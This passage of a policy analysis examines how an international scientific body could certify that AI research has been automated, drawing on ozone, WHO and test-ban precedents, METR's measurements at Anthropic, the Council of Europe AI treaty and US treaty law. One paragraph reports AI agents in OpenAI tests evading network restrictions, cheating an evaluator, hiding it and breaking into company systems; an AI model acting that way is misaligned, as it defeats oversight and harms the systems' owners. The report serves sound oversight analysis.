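The scientific body would also need access to the evidence. A few companies hold most of the information on research automation, in records of what their unreleased models can do, how staff use them and how much each new model improves on the last. The body would have to work quickly, because a finding about last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's.

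The decision rule has to specify how sure members must be as well as how many must agree. The hypothetical clause in which six of nine scientists decide sets no standard of proof, so two honest members could vote differently on the same figures because one requires near-certainty and the other only better than even odds.

Finally, rival governments have to accept the scientific body's findings. Appointing its members fairly helps but does not guarantee acceptance. The Soviet Union chose its own delegation to the 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests, yet American scientists could not get the Soviet side to reopen the report when new data came in.

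### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two bodies is the expert group, led by Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report. It published an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the series to a mandate from the governments at Bletchley. For the second edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content, so the advisers could comment on a finding but not remove it.

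The International AI Safety Report summarises research, and on the automation of AI research it has mostly summarised disagreement. The 2025 edition reported that experts variously expected AI to advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The 2026 edition said that progress up to 2030 might level off, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. That was a fair account of what people knew, but an arbiter would have to say which of these was happening and at which company.

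The 2025 edition also shows how quickly a careful survey goes out of date. The experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did far better than its predecessors on several hard tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. The group then issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time to inform the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

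China nominated an adviser for both editions. The United States nominated one for the first but declined to back the second.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's preliminary report (2026) lists two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian among them. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

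The reception was warmer in China, where a commentary from Fudan University praised the panel's first report as independent and non-politicised. The panel therefore has better standing in Beijing than in Washington, although an arbiter would probably have to rule on American companies first.

The panel's mandate limits its reports to the non-military domain and requires them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). A government could keep a project away from the panel by calling it military. But the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

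The preliminary report of July 2026 represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This works for a survey, but it leaves open what happens to a yes-or-no finding if twelve of the forty members disagree. The members openly acknowledge that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

The panel showed that it could work faster when it published a brief on 21 September about an incident from earlier that year. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's members relied on disclosures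 by the two companies and an investigation by METR, the nonprofit evaluator. They concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people can control more capable ones. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and they made no recommendations.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) question why the panel picked this incident, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and call it opaque. A triggered agreement would remove part of the problem, because governments would set the question in advance and the panel could not choose its cases. The panel's opacity would matter more, however, because its findings would have consequences.

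Bengio's multiple roles are a further complication. He co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, leads the International AI Safety Report, and helped convene the dialogues in which scientists called for red lines. These roles don't make his science worse, but a government disadvantaged by a finding would certainly bring them up.

| Need | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
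| Mandate | Summarise research on general-purpose AI | Assess AI outside the military domain, without recommendations |
| Access | Published research and company disclosures | Much the same, with no power to demand data |
| Speed | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Yearly, with briefs on new issues |
| Decision rule | The experts have full discretion | Broad consensus |
| Acceptance | China took part; the United States did not back the 2026 edition | China voted for the members; the United States voted against |

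### Bodies whose findings had effects

In their first reports, in 1989, the Montreal Protocol's expert panels found that halving CFC use would not stop chlorine from building up in the upper atmosphere. This finding contributed to the decision by the protocol's members the next year to end CFC production.

The evidence about ozone was also unusually open. In 2018 researchers reported, from air samples and without entering a factory, that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although all members were supposed to have stopped making it by 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The members asked their panels to investigate, China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Automated research gives off nothing that a distant instrument could sample. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity, but that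 doesn't show whether people or AI systems designed the experiment.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can act within days. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, its director-general decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. The government of the affected country gives its view but has no veto. If the government and the director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general consults the committee and then decides.

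Experts can still hesitate when the evidence is thin. The World Health Organization's committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to declare an emergency. By the time it met again on 30 January, confirmed cases had risen from about 600 to nearly 8,000. It recommended declaring an emergency, and the director-general did so that day. In July 2022 another committee divided nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, and the director-general declared one anyway. A declaration brings only temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

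Seismologists provide the best precedent for preparing a measurement before governments agree on a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. Government-appointed scientists met for twenty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, and ran three international trials in which they exchanged and analysed data. Their first report, in 1978, proposed a network of about 50 stations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations and a data centre much like the one in the trials.

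The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network works. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The data centre only circulates measurements; under the treaty, governments judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

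| Body | Who finds the facts | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Independent experts | Members of the protocol | Binding cuts |
| WHO emergency committees | Experts and WHO staff | The director-general | Non-binding recommendations |
| Test-ban data centre | Technical staff, with a worldwide network | Governments | An inspection, once the treaty is in force |
| Climate panel | Scientists, with summaries that governments approve | Nobody, on the basis of a finding alone | No automatic duty |

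The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the model people mention most often for AI, but it is the least like an arbiter. It assesses research in cycles of roughly five to seven years. Government delegates then approve the summaries line by line, which makes the science harder for governments to disown but can take days of argument over wording. No country has to do anything new when the panel reports a certain amount of warming. The two AI bodies have copied its reluctance to recommend policies but not its line-by-line approval, so they can publish faster, but governments can dismiss their findings more easily.

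### Why a yearly report is too slow

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a programmer four hours, its horizon is four hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

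If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a panel published its report when the horizon was 27 hours, it would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the next year's report.

| Time between reports | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times |
| One year | 10 times |

Drafting adds to the delay. At the current rate, the horizon would grow by about 40 per cent in eight weeks, the time between the end of writing and publication of the 2025 safety report. The UN panel's report of July 2026 takes its doubling time of four to seven months from an earlier study. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows a little over threefold in a year, so a government that planned for that rate would now underestimate a year's growth by a factor of three.

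An arbiter could work more like the WHO. Its staff would collect figures every month. If the figures passed a warning level, a standing committee would meet and have perhaps ten days to reach a finding.

The time horizon would not be enough by itself, because it measures how well models do on tasks with checkable answers. METR also gave models work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests and scoring philosophical arguments. Its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to study turns out to be the last part of research that needs people, an arbiter that watched only the time horizon would declare automation too early.

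Longer tasks also take more work to calibrate. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 200 hours would require 30,000 hours of skilled work. A team of 100 would need about two months to do this, and the horizon would grow by almost half in that time.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best evidence about research automation comes from an evaluator that a company gave inside access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. The material METR lists includes training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D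 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. On one of the main public measurements, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

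Suppose a treaty had set its threshold at a doubling on this index. An arbiter that had to be 95 per cent sure would find that Anthropic had not crossed it. An arbiter that had to act unless it could rule out a crossing would find that Anthropic had crossed it. One that used the best estimate would find Anthropic just below the threshold, and would probably have to reassess within weeks.

A company facing that question has some room in how it describes itself. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Both versions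 were defensible, but only someone with the private one could tell how close the company was to a factor of 2.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

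A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full text. The company refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

An international arbiter could work within some of these limits. It would not have to publish Anthropic's training methods to announce that a threshold had been crossed, and METR has shown that an evaluator can release a conclusion while keeping the evidence secret. But neither the Chinese nor the US government would have much reason to believe a finding that the other country's experts made about their own companies from secret evidence. Some members from each country would have to see the evidence,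 and they are the people the companies would least want to show it to. The arbiter might reduce the risk of leaks by letting a team from both countries examine records on the company's premises and leave with only the agreed figures.

The arbiter would also need a legal right of access, which METR lacked, since it was there at Anthropic's invitation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI institute, as it was free to do. An arbiter that depends on invitations could lose its access just as a company approached the threshold.

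The same right would have to apply to every leading developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, four American companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This shows that one evaluator can work with competing companies, but no Chinese company took part.

Security is another problem. METR reported two incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body that held the secrets of every frontier company would attract much more capable thieves. It would also be expensive. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

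### Would the power to trigger duties politicise the science?

Once a training run can be stopped because of a number, companies and governments will fight over it. They will lobby for sympathetic members on the scientific body, question the other members' motives and demand more studies. Scientists who know the consequences of a finding may also let them influence their judgment without meaning to.

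Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, several governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO declared one in June 2009, on the advice of a committee whose members' names it kept secret. The pandemic turned out to be milder than feared, and critics accused the experts of serving the vaccine makers. A review in 2011 found no evidence of that but criticised the secrecy. Although the experts had no part in the contracts, the large consequences that others had attached to their finding were enough to bring their integrity into question.

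The usual reply is that scientists would only report the automated share and how sure they were, and governments would decide what to do, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. This protects the scientists, but it also gives the country in the lead a second chance to refuse. If governments instead write the consequence into the treaty beforehand, nobody can reopen the decision at the trigger. But then every member of the panel knows that reporting 81 per cent rather than 79 would bring about that consequence.

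Scientific bodies can be drawn into political disputes even when they have no say in decisions. At the 2018 climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, even though the panel cannot oblige anyone to act.

Under a compromise, the scientific finding would immediately trigger light duties, such as a meeting and monthly reports. The halt would follow two weeks later unless two thirds of governments voted to block it. The scientists would not order the halt, and the country in the lead could not block it alone. The World Trade Organization has used a stronger version of this rule since 1995, under which rulings in trade disputes take effect unless every member agrees to reject them.

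The United States also resisted World Trade Organization rulings by blocking new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges left to hear a case. Drafters of an AI agreement could guard against this by letting the arbiter's members stay in office until governments choose their successors.

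## From principles to a treaty: the OECD and the Council of Europe

An arbiter's finding can oblige governments to act only if they have first agreed to a treaty, and they have adopted only one international treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. Five years earlier, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted non-binding principles on AI. This is the clearest case in AI of principles followed by a treaty, though the treaty is about human rights and sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities.

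### The OECD principles and the G20

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) began with a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted it in May 2019. The first 42 countries to adhere to it included Argentina and Brazil as well as the OECD's members (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019).

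Under the OECD text's five principles, everyone who builds or uses AI should aim to benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and the rule of law, be open about their systems, keep those systems secure and safe, and answer for how they work. The text also makes five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and retraining workers.

The OECD can also adopt "decisions", which legally bind its members. Governments chose a recommendation instead, which the OECD describes as a political commitment that they will do their best to implement. A month later, G20 leaders at the Osaka summit welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China and Russia are in the G20 but not the OECD, so the principles gained support well beyond the democracies. However, none of these governments took on a legal duty.

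The OECD has revised its text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to cover models that generate text and images. In May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. This modestly strengthened the principles. The original text had prepared for such a revision by requiring officials to report on the principles after five years, a requirement the AI summits lack.

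### How the Council of Europe reached a treaty

The Council of Europe's ministers agreed to study a legal framework for AI on 17 May 2019, five days before the OECD adopted its AI principles, so the idea of a treaty did not come from those principles. An ad hoc committee examined whether a treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate it, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

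The ministers told the second committee to write a framework convention that was "conducive to innovation" and contained "general common principles", so the negotiators knew from the start that they were writing a binding but fairly general text. They met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and seven other non-members took part, as did the European Union. China did not take part, and Russia's membership had ended in March 2022.

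In the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, the drafters list the OECD principles among the texts they took into account and say that the Bletchley Declaration and two other political declarations inspired the negotiations. But the committee had already been at work for a year and a half by the time of Bletchley, so that declaration can't have done much to start the process.

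The Council of Europe was also unusually well placed to produce a treaty. Its AI convention is number 225 in its treaty series, and its members already accept the authority of a human rights court. The United States and China have no comparable organisation in which their officials routinely turn shared principles into law.

### What the drafters kept and what they weakened

| Subject | OECD principles, as revised in 2024 | Council of Europe treaty | Change |
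|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence" its surroundings | The same, except for "may influence" | Copied |
| Transparency | Developers and users should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and help those it harms to challenge the result | Governments must ensure adequate transparency and give people a way to complain to an authority | Became a duty, with a route for complaints |
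| Accountability | Developers and users should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage | Governments must ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and have risks documented | Became a duty, but for fewer kinds of harm |
| Safety | Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, and people should be able to override them | Governments must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability | Weakened |

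The treaty's drafters took their definition of AI from the OECD's November 2023 revision, which came only four months before they finished. They explain that they wanted different countries and organisations to use the same terms. This is the best evidence that the non-binding text helped the binding one, since negotiators can spend a long time on definitions and the drafters had one ready to copy. But it is much easier to agree on a definition of AI than on a measure of how much AI research is automated.

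Suppose a city uses an AI system to reject someone's application for housing benefit. The OECD principles recommend but do not require that the city give the applicant enough information to challenge the decision. The treaty requires the national government to ensure that the applicant gets this information and can complain to an authority, at least where the government's other international obligations already require a remedy. A government that fails to do this is in breach of international law.

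The treaty weakened the OECD's safety principle more than any other, although safety is the principle that matters most for frontier AI. The OECD's 2019 principles said that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe", but the treaty's article on reliability requires governments only to promote reliability as they see fit. Another article calls on governments to allow supervised testing, and a third requires tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". The treaty also lacks the OECD's sentence about overriding harmful systems, but the OECD adopted that sentence after the treaty's drafters had finished.

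The treaty comes closest to a trigger in a clause about bans. If a government considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban". The clause is legally binding and has a consequence of a sort, but it specifies no quantity to measure and no threshold. Each government judges for itself whether a use is incompatible, and it can meet the duty by assessing the need for a ban and deciding against one.

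### Who wanted the exemptions?

The hardest question in the negotiations was what the treaty would cover. Governments must apply it to their own agencies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". It states its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. The explanatory report says these measures can include voluntary ones. A government could therefore meet a binding duty partly by encouraging companies to make non-binding promises.

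Three other exemptions matter for frontier AI. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that automated its research with unreleased models would probably fall under the research exemption, and its government could also call the work a matter of national security.

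It is hard to establish who asked for what in the negotiations. Ævarsdóttir (*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) followed them for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, an advisory body of national parliamentarians. She could attend the committee's full meetings but not the drafting sessions, which were open only to governments that might join the treaty. Those governments settled the final compromises on scope too late for the full committee to debate them properly.

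Campaigners suspected the United States. In an open letter to Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, they argued that if his department feared a conflict with American law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask "every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The letter is not evidence of what American negotiators said in private. But the United States did have a motive for wanting a choice over how the treaty covered companies, because Congress had passed no general AI law that would have let it meet a stricter duty.

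The security exemptions had wider appeal. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments had as much reason as the United States to want similar wording. Nobody needed to press for the defence exemption, because the Council of Europe's 1949 statute already excludes national defence from the organisation's work.

Ævarsdóttir called letting governments choose how to apply the treaty to companies "a significant loophole". In April 2024 her committee proposed eleven changes, including deleting the defence exemption, allowing security exceptions only where necessary, and requiring governments to set up procedures for banning harmful uses of AI. The ministers adopted the treaty a month later with none of these changes in its articles.

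### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU all signed that day. It was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database then listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified the treaty (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

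The Council of Europe (2024) treaty can enter into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the last ratification needed came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

Ratification by the EU would count towards the five the treaty needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. Its 27 countries are members, but none has signed separately. The three would therefore have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. This is a low bar, and none of them had ratified in two years, which suggests that few governments regard the treaty as urgent.

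The EU is the treaty's strongest supporter. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Joining therefore required little change, so the treaty is shallow for the EU by Downs and colleagues' measure. Norway will also apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

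Britain and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, and President Trump's rejection of global schemes for controlling AI makes American ratification unlikely while he is in office. Until a signatory ratifies or makes clear that it will not, international law requires it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

### A weak treaty or a first floor?

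Critics think the governments gave up too much to get a legally binding treaty. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, told the negotiators that their provisions were so general and "largely declarative" that countries would apply them in different ways. It also objected that the draft didn't ban any particular uses of AI. Europe's national human rights institutions warned that treating companies separately left an important gap in protection.

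The explanatory report supports them up to a point. The drafters say there that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights obligations, and that governments may comply by keeping measures they already have. A government with decent laws on privacy and discrimination might have little left to do. This looks like the trade-off between legal form and substance that Raustiala described.

The treaty does add some things that the OECD principles lack. Each member must have an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to the other members within two years of joining. Members cannot opt out of individual articles, apart from a limited reservation for federal states. But any member can leave the treaty at about three months' notice, which is shorter than the Cold War agreements required.

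The drafters reply that they kept the rules general so that governments could apply them flexibly as the technology changed. They also expect countries that choose lighter measures for companies to go further over time. Despite her criticisms, Ævarsdóttir accepted a version of this argument and hoped that reports and pressure from other members would close the loophole. An early Council of Europe draft mentioned adding "binding or non-binding instruments" for particular sectors, and the final preamble still allows for further instruments.

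The Council of Europe has built on a general treaty before. Its 1981 convention on data protection set out basic principles, and a 2001 protocol required its members to have independent supervisory authorities. That addition took twenty years. The ozone convention came with a deadline for a protocol, but the AI treaty has no timetable for additions. Its members will meet when necessary or when a majority asks, but only once the treaty is in force. Every member must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so any one of them can block it.

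The drafters' defence may be right, but it is untested, and for now the critics have the stronger case. If the negotiators left the rules on companies loose partly to keep the United States in the treaty, the result so far is that it has signed but not ratified. A stricter treaty among European countries might have achieved more, because most of them were going to regulate companies anyway. But it would have been less likely to grow into a global agreement, and the hope of such an agreement was one reason for inviting outsiders.

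The case is also weaker evidence that non-binding statements lead to treaties than the dates suggest. The OECD principles probably made the treaty a little easier to write, and there is no sign that they reduced the demand for one. But the Council of Europe had already begun working towards a treaty, and the governments involved broadly agreed about human rights. China and Russia accepted the principles through the G20 but did not join the treaty, so the binding text had the support of a narrower group of governments. A treaty on frontier AI would need China to take part.

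It would also be hard to add a trigger for automated research to this treaty, because a protocol would have to get around the exemptions for unreleased systems, national security and defence. However, one useful clause requires members to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. The drafters expressly said that the research exemption does not apply to this duty. Once the treaty is in force, a government worried about a model inside a laboratory could cite the clause when asking another member what it knows.

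## Who can bind the United States: treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, but the signature alone did not make the United States a party. The United States can complete a binding agreement in several ways, most of which do not require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American lawyers call an agreement a "treaty" only if it passes that vote, although international law treats all the binding forms alike.

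Suppose the United States and China agree to suspend the largest AI training runs for 90 days if a panel of scientists finds that AI systems do most AI research. American negotiators could put this promise in a treaty, an agreement approved by both houses of Congress, an agreement made on the president's own authority, or a political commitment. Their choice would determine who in Washington has to consent, whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have to suspend their training runs, and how easily a later president could withdraw.

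### The same promise in four forms

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. As Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, the Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. A ratified treaty would bind the United States, but probably not its companies. American courts enforce a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it works as domestic law without further legislation. A promise to stop private training runs is unlikely to qualify, because someone has to define which runs count, inspect data centres and fine companies that carry on. Both houses of Congress would therefore also have to pass a law.

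The president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement by ordinary majorities, as President Clinton did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Under the Senate's usual rules, ending debate would still take 60 votes. But a single Act could approve the agreement, order companies to comply and set the fines.

Presidents can make some binding agreements alone, using constitutional powers such as recognising foreign governments and commanding the armed forces. The limits of this authority are unclear, and it gives a president little power over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorisation from Congress. A president who ordered a laboratory to switch off its computers because of a deal with China would face the same objection.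 Existing laws on exports and emergencies might help, but Congress did not write them to stop a computation inside an American data centre.

The president can make a political commitment without anyone else's consent. The president could ask the laboratories to pause. They might agree if their Chinese rivals were pausing too, but they could refuse.

| Form | Who must consent | Must private laboratories stop? | Legislation needed | How a later president could leave |
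|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of senators present | Only if a law says so | An Act to define and enforce the suspension | By giving the notice the treaty requires, probably without Congress |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in each house | Yes, if the approving Act says so | The approving Act can cover everything | As the Act allows; if it is silent, presidents claim they can leave alone |
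| Agreement on the president's authority | The president | Not without a law that allows the order | A separate Act | By giving the notice the agreement requires |
| Political commitment | The president | No, but they can volunteer | An Act, if the president wants to compel them | By announcing it |

The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed. In 2018, Justice Department lawyers concluded that President Trump could leave NAFTA without Congress, because the law approving it did not say otherwise. Trump replaced NAFTA instead, so no court tested their view.

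However, a president's withdrawal from an agreement does not repeal the law that implements it. If Congress had ordered companies to suspend training when the panel reported, they would still have to obey after the president withdrew from the deal with China, unless the law tied their duty to the deal. Domestic legislation could therefore protect the suspension from a later president better than the two-thirds vote would.

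### Choosing the form

The two middle forms are both executive agreements, which are far more common than treaties. Between 1939 and 1989 the United States made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a State Department count cited in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

The State Department chooses between them through its Circular 175 procedure. An agency needs the department's approval before it negotiates a binding agreement and again before it concludes one. Officials weigh eight factors, which would conflict for the 90-day suspension. The promise would affect the whole country and need legislation, which favours going to Congress, but it would also be short and perhaps urgent, which favours an executive agreement. Officials also consider Congress's preference and how the United States has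 handled similar agreements, but no previous agreement is very similar. Courts seldom review the choice. An appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty, calling it a political question.

Congress has restricted which kinds of agreement can bind the United States to arms limits. Section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the government from using an Act of Congress to "obligate" the country to cut or cap its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or an agreement that Congress authorises by new legislation.

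It is unclear whether this covers AI training. A commercial model isn't obviously an armament, but the argument for coverage would be stronger if the suspension included military models. A president could answer that the section limits only actions under statutes, not powers that come directly from the Constitution. The word "obligate" also seems to leave out political commitments, which would explain how the first President Bush could give up thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 without a vote. The Senate has taken a stricter position than the statute. When it approved the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider significant arms limits only as treaties.

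President Nixon asked Congress to approve the SALT I interim agreement of May 1972 through legislation. The agreement froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a permanent treaty. Both houses approved it by joint resolution, which has the force of law. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to add a request that any future treaty not leave the United States with fewer weapons than the Soviet Union.

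SALT I is probably the best American model for the 90-day suspension, because it was short, binding and openly provisional. But it limited missiles that Nixon already commanded, so although he needed Congress to approve the agreement, he didn't need it to make anyone else comply.

### Two promises that nobody ratified

Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and asked the Senate to set it aside the following January, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Reagan disliked the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In effect, he turned an unratified treaty into a conditional political commitment. In May 1986 he accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the United States would no longer keep to the treaty's limits. That November the Air Force exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise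 missiles.

The limits had lasted more than seven years without ratification, longer than the treaty would have run. But they were easier to keep than a suspension of AI training would be, because they required little change to either side's plans.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to a triggered agreement than anything governments have signed on AI. Iran promised the United States and five other powers that it would, among other things, cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Sanctions relief would begin once IAEA inspectors had verified the required steps, which they did in January 2016. The deal had a measured quantity, a threshold, an arbiter and a consequence. Although Iran insisted that the deal was binding, the Obama administration had deliberately chosen not to make it legally binding because it had little hope of getting a treaty through the Senate.

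The deal also had a conditional penalty. If a participant complained of serious violations and the others could not settle the matter, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not keep the sanctions lifted on their own. The penalty had legal force because the Council had written it into a binding resolution.

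The American side of the Iran deal depended on existing laws that let the president waive sanctions. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway note in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that majorities in both houses opposed the deal but could not stop it. Because Obama had made the deal without needing Congress's approval, Trump could leave it without that approval too. In May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving and reimposed the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

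In 2020 the United States tried to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran, but most Security Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, over Russian and Chinese objections. The United States had kept its political commitment for less than three years, but the procedure for restoring sanctions, which was part of a binding resolution, still worked after ten.

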